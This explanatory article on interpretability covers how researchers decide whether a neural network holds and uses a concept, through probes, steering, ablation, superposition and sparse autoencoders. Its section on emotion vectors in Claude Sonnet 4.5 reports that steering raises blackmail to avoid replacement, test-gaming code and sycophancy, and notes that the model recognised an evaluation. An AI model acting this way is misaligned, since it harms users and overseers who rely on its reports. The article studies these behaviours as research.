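Shani uses a stricter definition, following the psychologist Gregory Murphy. *Categories and Concepts*, a Noba textbook chapter, defines a category as a set of things in the world, such as trucks, and a concept as a person's mental representation of that set. Concepts let people apply what they learn about a few things to many others. Someone who hears that a classroom projector has a halogen bulb will probably expect the next projector to have one too. Shani adds that human concepts are hierarchical, combine in systematic ways, and stay stable across encounters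 and individuals.

On this account, having a concept takes more than being able to sort things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without having a concept of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. Many theorists also require that concepts recombine freely, so that anyone who can think that birds fly and that trout swim can also think that trout fly. A direction that separates contracts from other texts might be more like the ability to hear /r/ than like a concept of contracts.

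Shani argues that the features researchers recover from language models fall far short of human concepts, partly because different random starts yield different features. Researchers extract these features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into candidate concepts, so some of the instability may come from the autoencoders rather than the model. Shani also cites evidence that language models combine concepts unreliably, but that evidence dates from 2023 and is a weak guide to current models.

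Human concepts are also less stable than the definition suggests. In one experiment, psychologists asked people questions such as whether an olive is a fruit, then asked them again two weeks later. On borderline items, people changed their answers up to 22 percent of the time. People also draw on different knowledge of birds when they plan a hunt than when they consider buying a parrot. The encyclopedia accounts for this by separating the concept of a bird, which stays the same, from stored information about birds, which people use selectively.

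According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), a language model's representation of a concept shifts with the context, while the relations among the shifted versions stay consistent. If so, a search for one fixed direction could miss a concept that is stable only in those relations.

### Extension and meaning

The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "cat" is all cats. The *meaning* is what the concept conveys about those things and how it connects to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. Two concepts can have the same extension but different meanings. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but a reader can learn something from being told that they do.

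Labeled photographs give a network part of a concept's extension, the set of things the concept applies to. The person who labels a picture "cat" knows a lot about cats, but only the label enters the data. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that a network can still pick up some of the concept's meaning. A network trained to recognize both cats and dogs may learn to detect fur, paws and eyes, and so learn a connection between being a cat and having fur. Räz also discusses a network trained to classify scenes that, according to the researchers who examined it, acquired the concept of an airplane from pictures labeled "airfield" and "hangar". The unit they found might instead respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, since examples alone don't easily separate the two. Training also favors only connections that help the network predict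 its labels, so photographs of cats and dogs won't teach it that cats are pregnant for about nine weeks.

Text supplies the connections much more directly, often by stating them outright. Even when it doesn't, the words that tend to appear near "cat" reveal a lot about cats, so a model that tracks such patterns can learn that cats purr, chase mice and visit vets. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that learning to predict language is enough to produce representations with much of the structure of human concepts. Text can even carry some information about how things look. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites evidence that language models partly capture the visual relations between colors.

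A text-only model learns about the extension only indirectly, because it sorts descriptions of cats rather than the cats themselves. It can still learn to recognize that "the tabby", "my neighbor's pet" and "it" all refer to one animal in a story. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this kind of tracking across varied descriptions as the first tier of understanding. A photo classifier has roughly the opposite strengths, and a model trained on both images and text can get some of each.

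Someone who thinks arthritis affects muscles will apply the word to the wrong cases. Many philosophers would say that this person still has the concept of arthritis but is mistaken about it, because what a concept refers to depends partly on the thinker's links to the outside world. Activations show which cases a model groups together, but not whether an odd grouping is a mistake about contracts, for example, or a correct use of some other concept.

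### Concepts without a human description

In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" identifiable across different contexts. A dog and the color red qualify, and so does a unit that people have no words for. Other researchers exclude such units. Räz classifies content that humans can't comprehend as non-conceptual, and *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) defines concepts as human-interpretable.

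Both sides could agree on everything inside a network and still count its concepts differently. The broader definition, which includes patterns that nobody can describe, seems more useful for developers. Under the narrower one, a team that had described every describable pattern would have a complete list of the model's concepts, even if the model also relied on a hundred patterns that nobody could describe. The broader definition also has a precedent in philosophy, where Christopher Peacocke has argued that there can be concepts humans will never acquire because of their intellectual limits.

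The survey has a stricter definition of a *feature*, the structure in the activations that carries a concept. A feature must predict when the concept is present and causally affect the behavior associated with it, which combines the standards of readability and use. But elsewhere Barez and colleagues describe features as representations of human-interpretable concepts. Taken literally, this would mean that concepts that people can't describe have no features.

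### A test with small networks

People can always argue about the definition of a contract or a cat. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* by looking for concepts with exact mathematical definitions.

They worked with *groups*. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, subject to a few conditions. The numbers from 0 to 99 form a group under addition that wraps around at 100, so that 60 + 70 = 30. This group has an *identity element*, 0, which leaves every number unchanged. It is *commutative*, meaning that order makes no difference. It also contains *subgroups*, smaller sets that are groups themselves, such as the even numbers.

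The team trained small networks to predict the result of combining two members. The networks received the members as arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the data marked 0 as special or separated even numbers from odd ones. This group has 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs of members, and the networks trained on 80 percent of them in the runs the team describes in detail. Other networks learned to combine rearrangements of a few objects, or rotations and reflections of a polygon.

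The team then looked for signs of each concept in the course of training, in the network's answers to questions containing symbols it had never seen, and in its activations.

| Concept | Course of training | Unseen symbols | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commutativity | Yes | Yes, but weakly | Yes |
| Identity element | No | No | No test available |
| Subgroups | No | Not tested | Yes, in some runs |

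For commutativity, the basic measure was how often a network gave the same answer in both orders, right or wrong:

consistency = (pairs with the same answer to *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*) / (all pairs tested)

This number can mislead, because a lookup table that had memorized every answer would score 1, and the networks scored high at the very start of training by giving the same wrong answer to almost everything. So the team compared swapped questions, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, with questions that only share a result, such as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6. Agreement rose faster during training for the swapped questions, and their activations were more alike. On unseen symbols, the answers in the two orders agreed more often than the 1 percent expected from guessing, but agreement never recovered from its early drop. The transformer's design may explain part of the agreement, since this type of network starts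 from nearly the same representation of a symbol in either position. The team concluded that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

Two imperfect tests found no sign that the networks recognized the identity element. Accuracy on questions with 0 rose in step with accuracy on everything else, and no network could reliably work out that an unseen symbol plus 0 gives the same symbol. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network gets no training signal for a symbol it has never received as input and so can't learn which output stands for the same number. It could have a correct rule for 0 with familiar numbers and still fail. The team also couldn't think of a pattern in the activations that would amount to recognizing the identity.

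The tests gave conflicting results for subgroups. Networks were no better at combining two members of a subgroup than at other questions. But a linear *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could often detect whether both inputs belonged to the subgroup. It did worse with random sets of the same size, so it was probably detecting real mathematical structure.

The two results are compatible, because one concerns performance and the other what a researcher can read. The performance test also works only if knowing about even numbers helps mainly with pairs of even numbers. A network could use evenness on every question, since odd plus even is always odd and odd plus odd is always even. Its accuracy would then improve on all pairs, and the test would miss the concept.

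None of the three tests changes the activations and measures the effect, so none gives direct evidence that the model uses the concept. Studies that reverse-engineer such networks go further, but they haven't settled the matter. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain the algorithm behind group operations. One team offered an explanation in 2023, a second called it incomplete and proposed an alternative based on shifted copies of subgroups, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

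The probe results also varied a lot, even between runs with identical settings. For rearrangements of five objects, transformers that took more than 100 passes through the data to learn the task had a readable subgroup, but those that took 20 to 50 did not. Two networks that perform equally well can therefore differ in the concepts they appear to contain.

### Matching the standard to the question

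Developers lose less than philosophers do by giving each sense of "concept" its own label, as long as they choose a standard that fits what they want to know. Among philosophers, the choice of a definition goes with real disagreements about how to study the mind. Margolis and Laurence object that separating the labels in this way would make almost any dispute look merely verbal, including the one between evolutionary biologists and creationists about what humans are.

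Suppose a bank asks whether its loan model takes applicants' religion into account. It needs evidence that information about religion affects the model's decisions, because the activations may carry such information, perhaps from names, without it having any effect. If the bank is instead worried that someone could extract applicants' religion from the model, information that can be read from the activations is a problem even if it doesn't affect decisions.

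Putting a concept into words requires knowing what it means as well as which things it covers. To find out whether a model's concepts resemble human ones, researchers need the structured sense of "concept", which includes how a concept connects to other things. A model and a person could sort a thousand photographs into the same groups but connect those groups to quite different things.

A complete list of a model's concepts would have to include concepts that no one can describe. Kvinge and colleagues knew in advance which structures to look for, and they acknowledge that this avoids the main difficulty. If their networks had also formed a concept that no mathematician has defined, none of the tests would have detected it.

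## Telling a concept the model uses from one it merely contains

The bank that worries religion affects its loan decisions needs evidence that its model uses religion, but developers usually begin a search for a concept by checking whether the model's activations contain the information.

### Reading a concept with a probe

The usual tool for this check is a probe, like the ones Kvinge and colleagues used to look for subgroups. In its simplest form it adds up the activations, each multiplied by a number of its own, and turns the total into a probability:

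score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here the *h*s are the activations, and the *w*s and *b* are the probe's parameters. To build a probe for contracts, researchers collect passages that people have labeled as about contracts or not, run them through the model and record the activations. They then train only the *w*s and *b*, keeping the model's own weights fixed, and test the probe on passages that weren't used to train it.

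The *w*s form a direction. With the earlier toy direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) and a *b* of −1, the activation (2, 0, 1), which had a reading of 2.2, has a score of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77. The activation (0, 3, −1), which had a reading of −0.6, has a score of −1.6 and a probability of 0.17. A researcher who wants a yes or a no can set the probability threshold at 0.5.

An influential early version, in Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues' *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), let people define a concept for an image classifier by giving examples, without knowing anything about the network. To define stripes, a user gathers pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations they produce. The *concept activation vector* is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. Thirty pictures from a search engine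 were sometimes enough.

The method, called TCAV, then measures how the network's output responds to that direction. For each photograph of a zebra it calculates

sensitivity = (zebra score after a tiny step along the stripe vector − zebra score before) / size of the step

and the TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the sensitivity is positive. If stripes push the zebra score up in 90 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign counts, so a concept with a minute effect on every photograph can still get a perfect score.

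Kim and colleagues warned that a set of randomly chosen pictures also produces a vector. They therefore trained each concept's vector repeatedly, typically 500 times with different random pictures for contrast, and kept the concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This ruled out a result in which dots had seemed important for recognizing zebras. They also trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of which were wrong, and then tested each network on pictures without captions. For cabs, both this test and TCAV indicated that the networks relied mainly on the picture.

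Unlike an ordinary probe, TCAV tests whether the output depends on the direction. It doesn't establish what the direction stands for, because a vector made from examples can pick up anything the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example CEOs wore suits.

### When the probe does the work

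A sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input, so its success may reflect the probe's own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this.

Their main example was reading a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "ship" might always be tag 17. Nothing about language could help a probe guess these tags, so it had to memorize them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

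| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task, and it could learn nonsense almost as well as grammar. Even the linear probe memorized a lot.

A comparison with an untrained network made the accuracies look even less impressive. Hewitt and Liang put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 96.6 percent for ELMo's second trained layer. Selectivity differed more. It was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the probe on the trained layer probably depended less on recognizing individual words. Accuracy alone would have suggested that this layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

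Other researchers have disputed the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a probe should be penalized for memorizing, and recommends more complex probes because a weak one may miss information that is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It would have ranked as the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. This objection seems right, since activations usually reveal which word is present, and the word determines its random tag.

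By contrast, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity agreed closely with another control-based criterion, and recommended such controls over accuracy alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise. It scores a probe by how compactly it can encode the labels given the activations, so the score reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final accuracy.

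Much of this disagreement disappears once the purpose of the probe is clear. If the bank fears that someone could extract applicants' religion from its model, it should use the strongest probe it can build, because an attacker would. If it wants to know whether training led the model to organize applicants by religion, a strong probe could mislead it, so the control is valuable.

### When the probe reads something else

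A selective probe can still be picking up something that only correlates with the concept. Researchers found that a linear probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produces in the language model Llama-2, and took this as a sign of something like an internal map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried the same prediction with *static word vectors*, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, computed from which words tend to appear together. The only processing of the input is averaging.

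The word vectors accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation in coordinates, compared with about 88 percent for Llama-2. Some of the clues to location came from words that don't state one. Names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of southern places had vectors closer to "dengue".

Llama-2 was clearly better, mostly because it put places in the right country. Guessing the average position of a place's true country would account for 96 percent of the variation, and the probe ordered places poorly within countries. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, its predictions for that continent were worse than guessing the continent's average position. The activations do contain information about where places are, but the probe's accuracy is weak evidence for a map, because a map should help most with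 ordering places within a country and locating places on an unfamiliar continent, where the probe did worst.

### Switching parts off and turning them up

The two standard tests of use are ablation and steering. In an *ablation*, researchers switch off part of a network, for instance by setting its output to zero, and see what changes. In *steering*, they add a direction to the activations:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

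Adding the toy contract direction at strength 2 to the activation (0, 3, −1) gives (1.6, 3, 0.2), and the reading rises from −0.6 to 1.4. If the model then continues a recipe in the style of a lease, the direction affects what it writes.

Ablation can miss a part that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, gives a simple example. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal. A researcher who tried them one at a time would conclude that the network used neither. But forcing *A* to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that the output depends on *A*. In large language models, too, other parts can compensate for one that researchers remove.

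Here the researcher knows both pathways beforehand, but in a large network the backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which combination of changes would expose it.

Steering can also make it look as if a model uses a concept when it doesn't. A strong push can put activations into a state that no real input produces, and the network's response there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases where editing activations had an effect because it activated an alternative pathway that the network wasn't using. If a "contract" direction also carries formality, adding it could change the text only by changing how formal it is.

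Researchers can guard against some of this by keeping the push small, testing pushes of the same size in other directions, and both adding and subtracting the direction. Adding a direction shows that the model can respond to it. Subtracting it when the model is already showing the behavior comes closer to showing that the direction was contributing, although subtracting too much can overshoot zero and also put the model in an unusual state.

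### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues. The study applies nearly all of these methods to one family of concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time.

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 story topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence. For each pair of emotion and topic, Claude wrote 12 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 205,200 stories in total. The instructions prohibited the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers read ten random stories for each of thirty emotions to check that they conveyed the emotion.

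The team then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion was

emotion vector = average for that emotion's stories − average across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.

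The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion, so the team cleaned them. It recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which these varied most, taking enough of them to cover half the variation. Then it removed those directions from every emotion vector. For a direction *u* of length 1, the calculation is

cleaned vector = vector − (reading along *u*) × *u*

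In the toy example, removing (0.8, 0, 0.6) from the vector (2, 0, 1) leaves (0.24, 0, −0.32), whose reading along the removed direction is zero. The main findings also held without the cleaning.

On a large collection of other documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. The "desperate" vector also made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more probable as the next token. These results are consistent with the labels, but a vector that tracked only emotional vocabulary might produce them too.

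The most informative check changed only the dose in a prompt. One prompt read "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with doses from safe to dangerous. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), as the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the model's reply. In another version, the user reports feeling great and asks for more Tylenol. Early layers hardly distinguished 1,000 mg from 8,000 mg, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, even though the user had described only relief.

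Emotional vocabulary can't explain this, because the words barely changed. But the vector might track danger instead of fear, since frightening situations nearly always involve danger. The test is therefore better evidence against the idea that the vector just detects emotional words than it is evidence that the vector represents fear in particular.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to build a probe that would track a character's lasting emotional state, whether or not the character showed it. On held-back dialogues, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of its training data. They found no sign of a lasting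 emotional state for any character. The original vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, for users and fictional characters as well as for Claude.

### Effects on preferences

To find out whether the model used the vectors, the team first measured the model's stated preferences. They wrote a list of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. From these they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

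The researchers then measured the emotion vectors while the model read each activity. The activity of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and "hostile" had a correlation of −0.74. (A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would be none.)

These correlations alone don't show that the model uses the concepts, so the team tested this by steering the model. It divided the activities into two equal groups and added a vector while the model read those in one group. Adding the "blissful" vector raised that group's scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an equally rated one half the time, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" added and about 15 percent with "hostile" added.

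They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector's activity had correlated with preference, the more steering with it shifted preference (correlation 0.85). This is hard for a skeptic to explain, because readings from an undisturbed model predicted both the direction and the rough size of a separate intervention's effect. However, the intervention was large, at half the typical size of the residual stream.

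### Effects on misaligned behavior

The third part of the study used pushes of at most a tenth of that typical size and looked at behavior that developers want to prevent. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team had to use an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version showed so many signs of recognizing the scenario as a test that it wouldn't blackmail anyone.

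| Steering in one blackmail scenario | Share of runs with blackmail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate", strength 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from "desperate", strength 0.05 | 0% |
| Toward "calm", strength 0.05 | 0% |
| Away from "calm", strength 0.05 | 66% |

The paper gives 22 percent as the rate for this one scenario, but Anthropic's summary gives it as the rate across a suite of scenarios.

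The team also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only on the test cases. As steering along "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. The same change along "calm" lowered it from about 65 percent to about 10 percent. On a task to add up a list of numbers, some runs steered toward "desperate" cheated with no visible sign of emotion, so someone reading only the transcript would have missed the cause.

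Steering the model toward the positive emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more inclined to agree with users' false beliefs, and steering it away from those emotions made it harsher.

Several details suggest that the effect depends on which emotion is pushed, not just on the size of the push. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. "Angry" increased blackmail at low strength but reduced it at high strength, when the model sent news of the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage. A behavior score can therefore mislead, since blackmail fell in this case because the model switched to different misconduct.

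The evidence that the model uses the concept "desperate" is strong. Steering the model away from that concept's direction reduced blackmail from 22 percent to zero, which suggests that the direction's ordinary activity had been contributing. The researchers expect behavior this complex to involve many other representations too.

### What the study leaves open

The researchers chose the 171 words, so the method could find only emotions on their list. Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors reflect what Claude associates with each word when it writes short fiction. The team concedes that the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories. A separate question is whether "desperate" names the direction that increases blackmail better than "urgent" or "cornered" would.

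The researchers also do not claim that the model feels anything. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behavior that resemble an emotional person's and that the emotion concepts help cause. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly treats the evidence as support for emotion concepts, not for complete artificial emotions.

Barenholtz objects to the evidence from reading the vectors. The ban on emotion words did not remove the vocabulary that accompanies them. In one of the study's sample stories for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. Barenholtz represented each of 709 stories on 12 emotions by the average of its static word vectors. Another model had written these stories under the same instructions for an independent replication. The averages scored 0.84 to 0.88 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.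 They picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51 percent of stories, against about 8 percent for guessing.

An average of word vectors ignores word order and does no computation over the story, so reading emotions from such stories is poor evidence that a model has emotion concepts in any rich sense. Barenholtz notes that the comparison does not extend to the dose test, where the words stay nearly the same, or to steering, and points to those experiments as the most likely source of evidence about the model itself.

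### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

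*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that it is harder to get rid of there. In the paper's opening example, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. They looked for patterns in its activations that matched whether a review was positive. They found "significant" correlations, and a probe did better than guessing. The paper cites similar results for other methods, including sparse autoencoders and some causal techniques.

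Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it isn't a statistical fluke. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a review that contains "wonderful" still produces different activations from one that contains "dreadful". A probe can learn that difference, even though it doesn't come from the model's training.

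The proposed test is to run the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network and count how often they do as well as the trained one:

*p* = (1 + randomized networks that score at least as high) / (1 + all randomized networks)

If 3 of 100 randomized networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none match, *p* is about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 randomized networks.

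On a larger set of 1,000 film review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed this comparison. The researchers also tested a small language model, Pythia-160m, by keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing everything above them. By the last layers, the fully trained model held modestly but significantly more information about the location of places than the randomized versions did.

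A layer that fails this test may still contain the information and even use it. The failure means only that the probe's accuracy is no evidence that training put the information there. The paper therefore recommends that researchers say which comparison they made, since comparisons with random weights, shuffled labels and half-trained networks test different things. It also recommends that they report their uncertainty and every explanation that fits equally well. For the two-unit network, before anyone forces a unit to 1, that means reporting that either pathway is enough. Some of these checks need no more computation than running the model once. The paper exempts exploratory work that only aims to suggest hypotheses.

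For the emotion study, a fully randomized network would be a useful comparison for the readings but not for the steering, because it couldn't write a coherent email. A better comparison for the steering would be to shuffle the emotion labels on the stories, compute vectors in the usual way and steer with them at strength 0.05. If those vectors also raised the blackmail rate from 22 percent to about 72 percent, the label "desperate" would not explain the increase. That outcome is unlikely, because the team computed the "desperate", "calm" and "happy" vectors the same way and they had contrasting effects.

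## Which parts of a network carry concepts, and whether there is one right list

To find concepts that aren't on a list like the 171 emotion words, researchers have to divide a network into parts and work out what each part responds to, and it isn't obvious what the parts should be.

Researchers can start with a single neuron, because its output is easy to compare across inputs. Early studies of image classifiers found many neurons that matched recognizable things, and some that matched several. *Zoom In* (2020), a paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, popularized the best-known example, a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars (AISafety.info, *What are polysemantic neurons*). Such a neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A developer who sees it fire doesn't know whether the picture shows a cat or a car, and switching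 it off may affect how the network handles both.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects other early evidence. A 2013 study of image models found single neurons no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. A 2020 study of a small language model found that its neurons responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the proposal that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this in very small networks and found that the directions formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. The triangle is small enough to work through by hand.

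Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network has to keep track of cats, cars and bridges. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

bridge = (−0.5, −0.87)

If several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their directions. Reading it along each direction, as in the earlier toy examples, gives these values:

| Present in the picture | Activation | Cat reading | Car reading | Bridge reading |
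| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes this interference. When two concepts are present, each has a reading of only 0.5, so a later layer that responds only to readings above 0.75 would miss both. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish them from an empty picture.

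Packing in extra concepts is more worthwhile when the concepts rarely occur together. If each of three concepts appears in 1 picture out of 100, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 1 picture out of 3,400. If each appears in half of the pictures, two or more appear together in half of them. The toy networks packed in more extra concepts as the concepts became rarer.

The first neuron in this example outputs 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a bridge. Because it responds to all three, anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic, although the network stores three distinct concepts.

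But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. Two neurons could store just two concepts, along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. *Toy Models of Superposition* also warns that its geometry may be partly peculiar to the toy networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the geometry changes with the training objective and with how the concepts correlate in the data.

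### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores concepts along overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the concepts in advance. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. For an activation *h*, it computes

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of *W*_enc is a direction to read along, and σ sets negative readings to zero. The result, *z*, contains one number for each *feature*, the autoencoder's candidate for a concept. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions in *W*_dec, each multiplied by its feature's number. There are usually many more features than numbers in *h*, but only a few should be active at once. Training therefore minimizes

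loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

where ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction and α sets the price of using features. Many newer versions drop the price and simply keep the *k* largest entries of *z*.

The penalty on feature strengths leads the autoencoder to the triangle. When each picture contains one concept and α = 0.1, a dictionary of the three triangle directions rebuilds every activation exactly, using one feature at strength 1, so the loss is always 0.1. A dictionary with four features, for right, left, up and down, also rebuilds every activation exactly, but it describes a car as 0.5 of "left" plus 0.87 of "up", at a loss of about 0.137. Its average loss over the three concepts is about 0.124, so training favors the triangle.

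*Decomposing language models into understandable components* announced Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders in 2023. By 2024, researchers had applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature in Claude responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening that feature made the model keep bringing up the bridge. An Anthropic information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, presented the method as a way to find out how a model represents ideas such as "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris".

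Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) traces these two hopes to papers from 2022 and 2023. Both assume that a network has one true list of features and that the autoencoder finds it.

### The return to neurons

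In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of units as an autoencoder's features, and used the neurons to trace how the model arrives at an output.

In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped discover the original evidence for superposition but argues in the essay that the field misread it. *Zoom In* had described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought this stored the car signal so that later neurons could recover it. According to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with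 the right structure.

The essay also reports experiments on Inception V1, an image classifier that Olah studied for years. Its last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with an improved architecture but the same size and data, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against superposition, at least in image classifiers, because a network with too few neurons should have combined unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

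The essay's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in these models can output positive or negative numbers, and the audits examined each sign, or *pole*, separately. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

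The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't measure progress on one scale, because the models, tools and standards all differ. Also, when a neuron does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative, counting its positive and negative poles separately turns it into two clean units.

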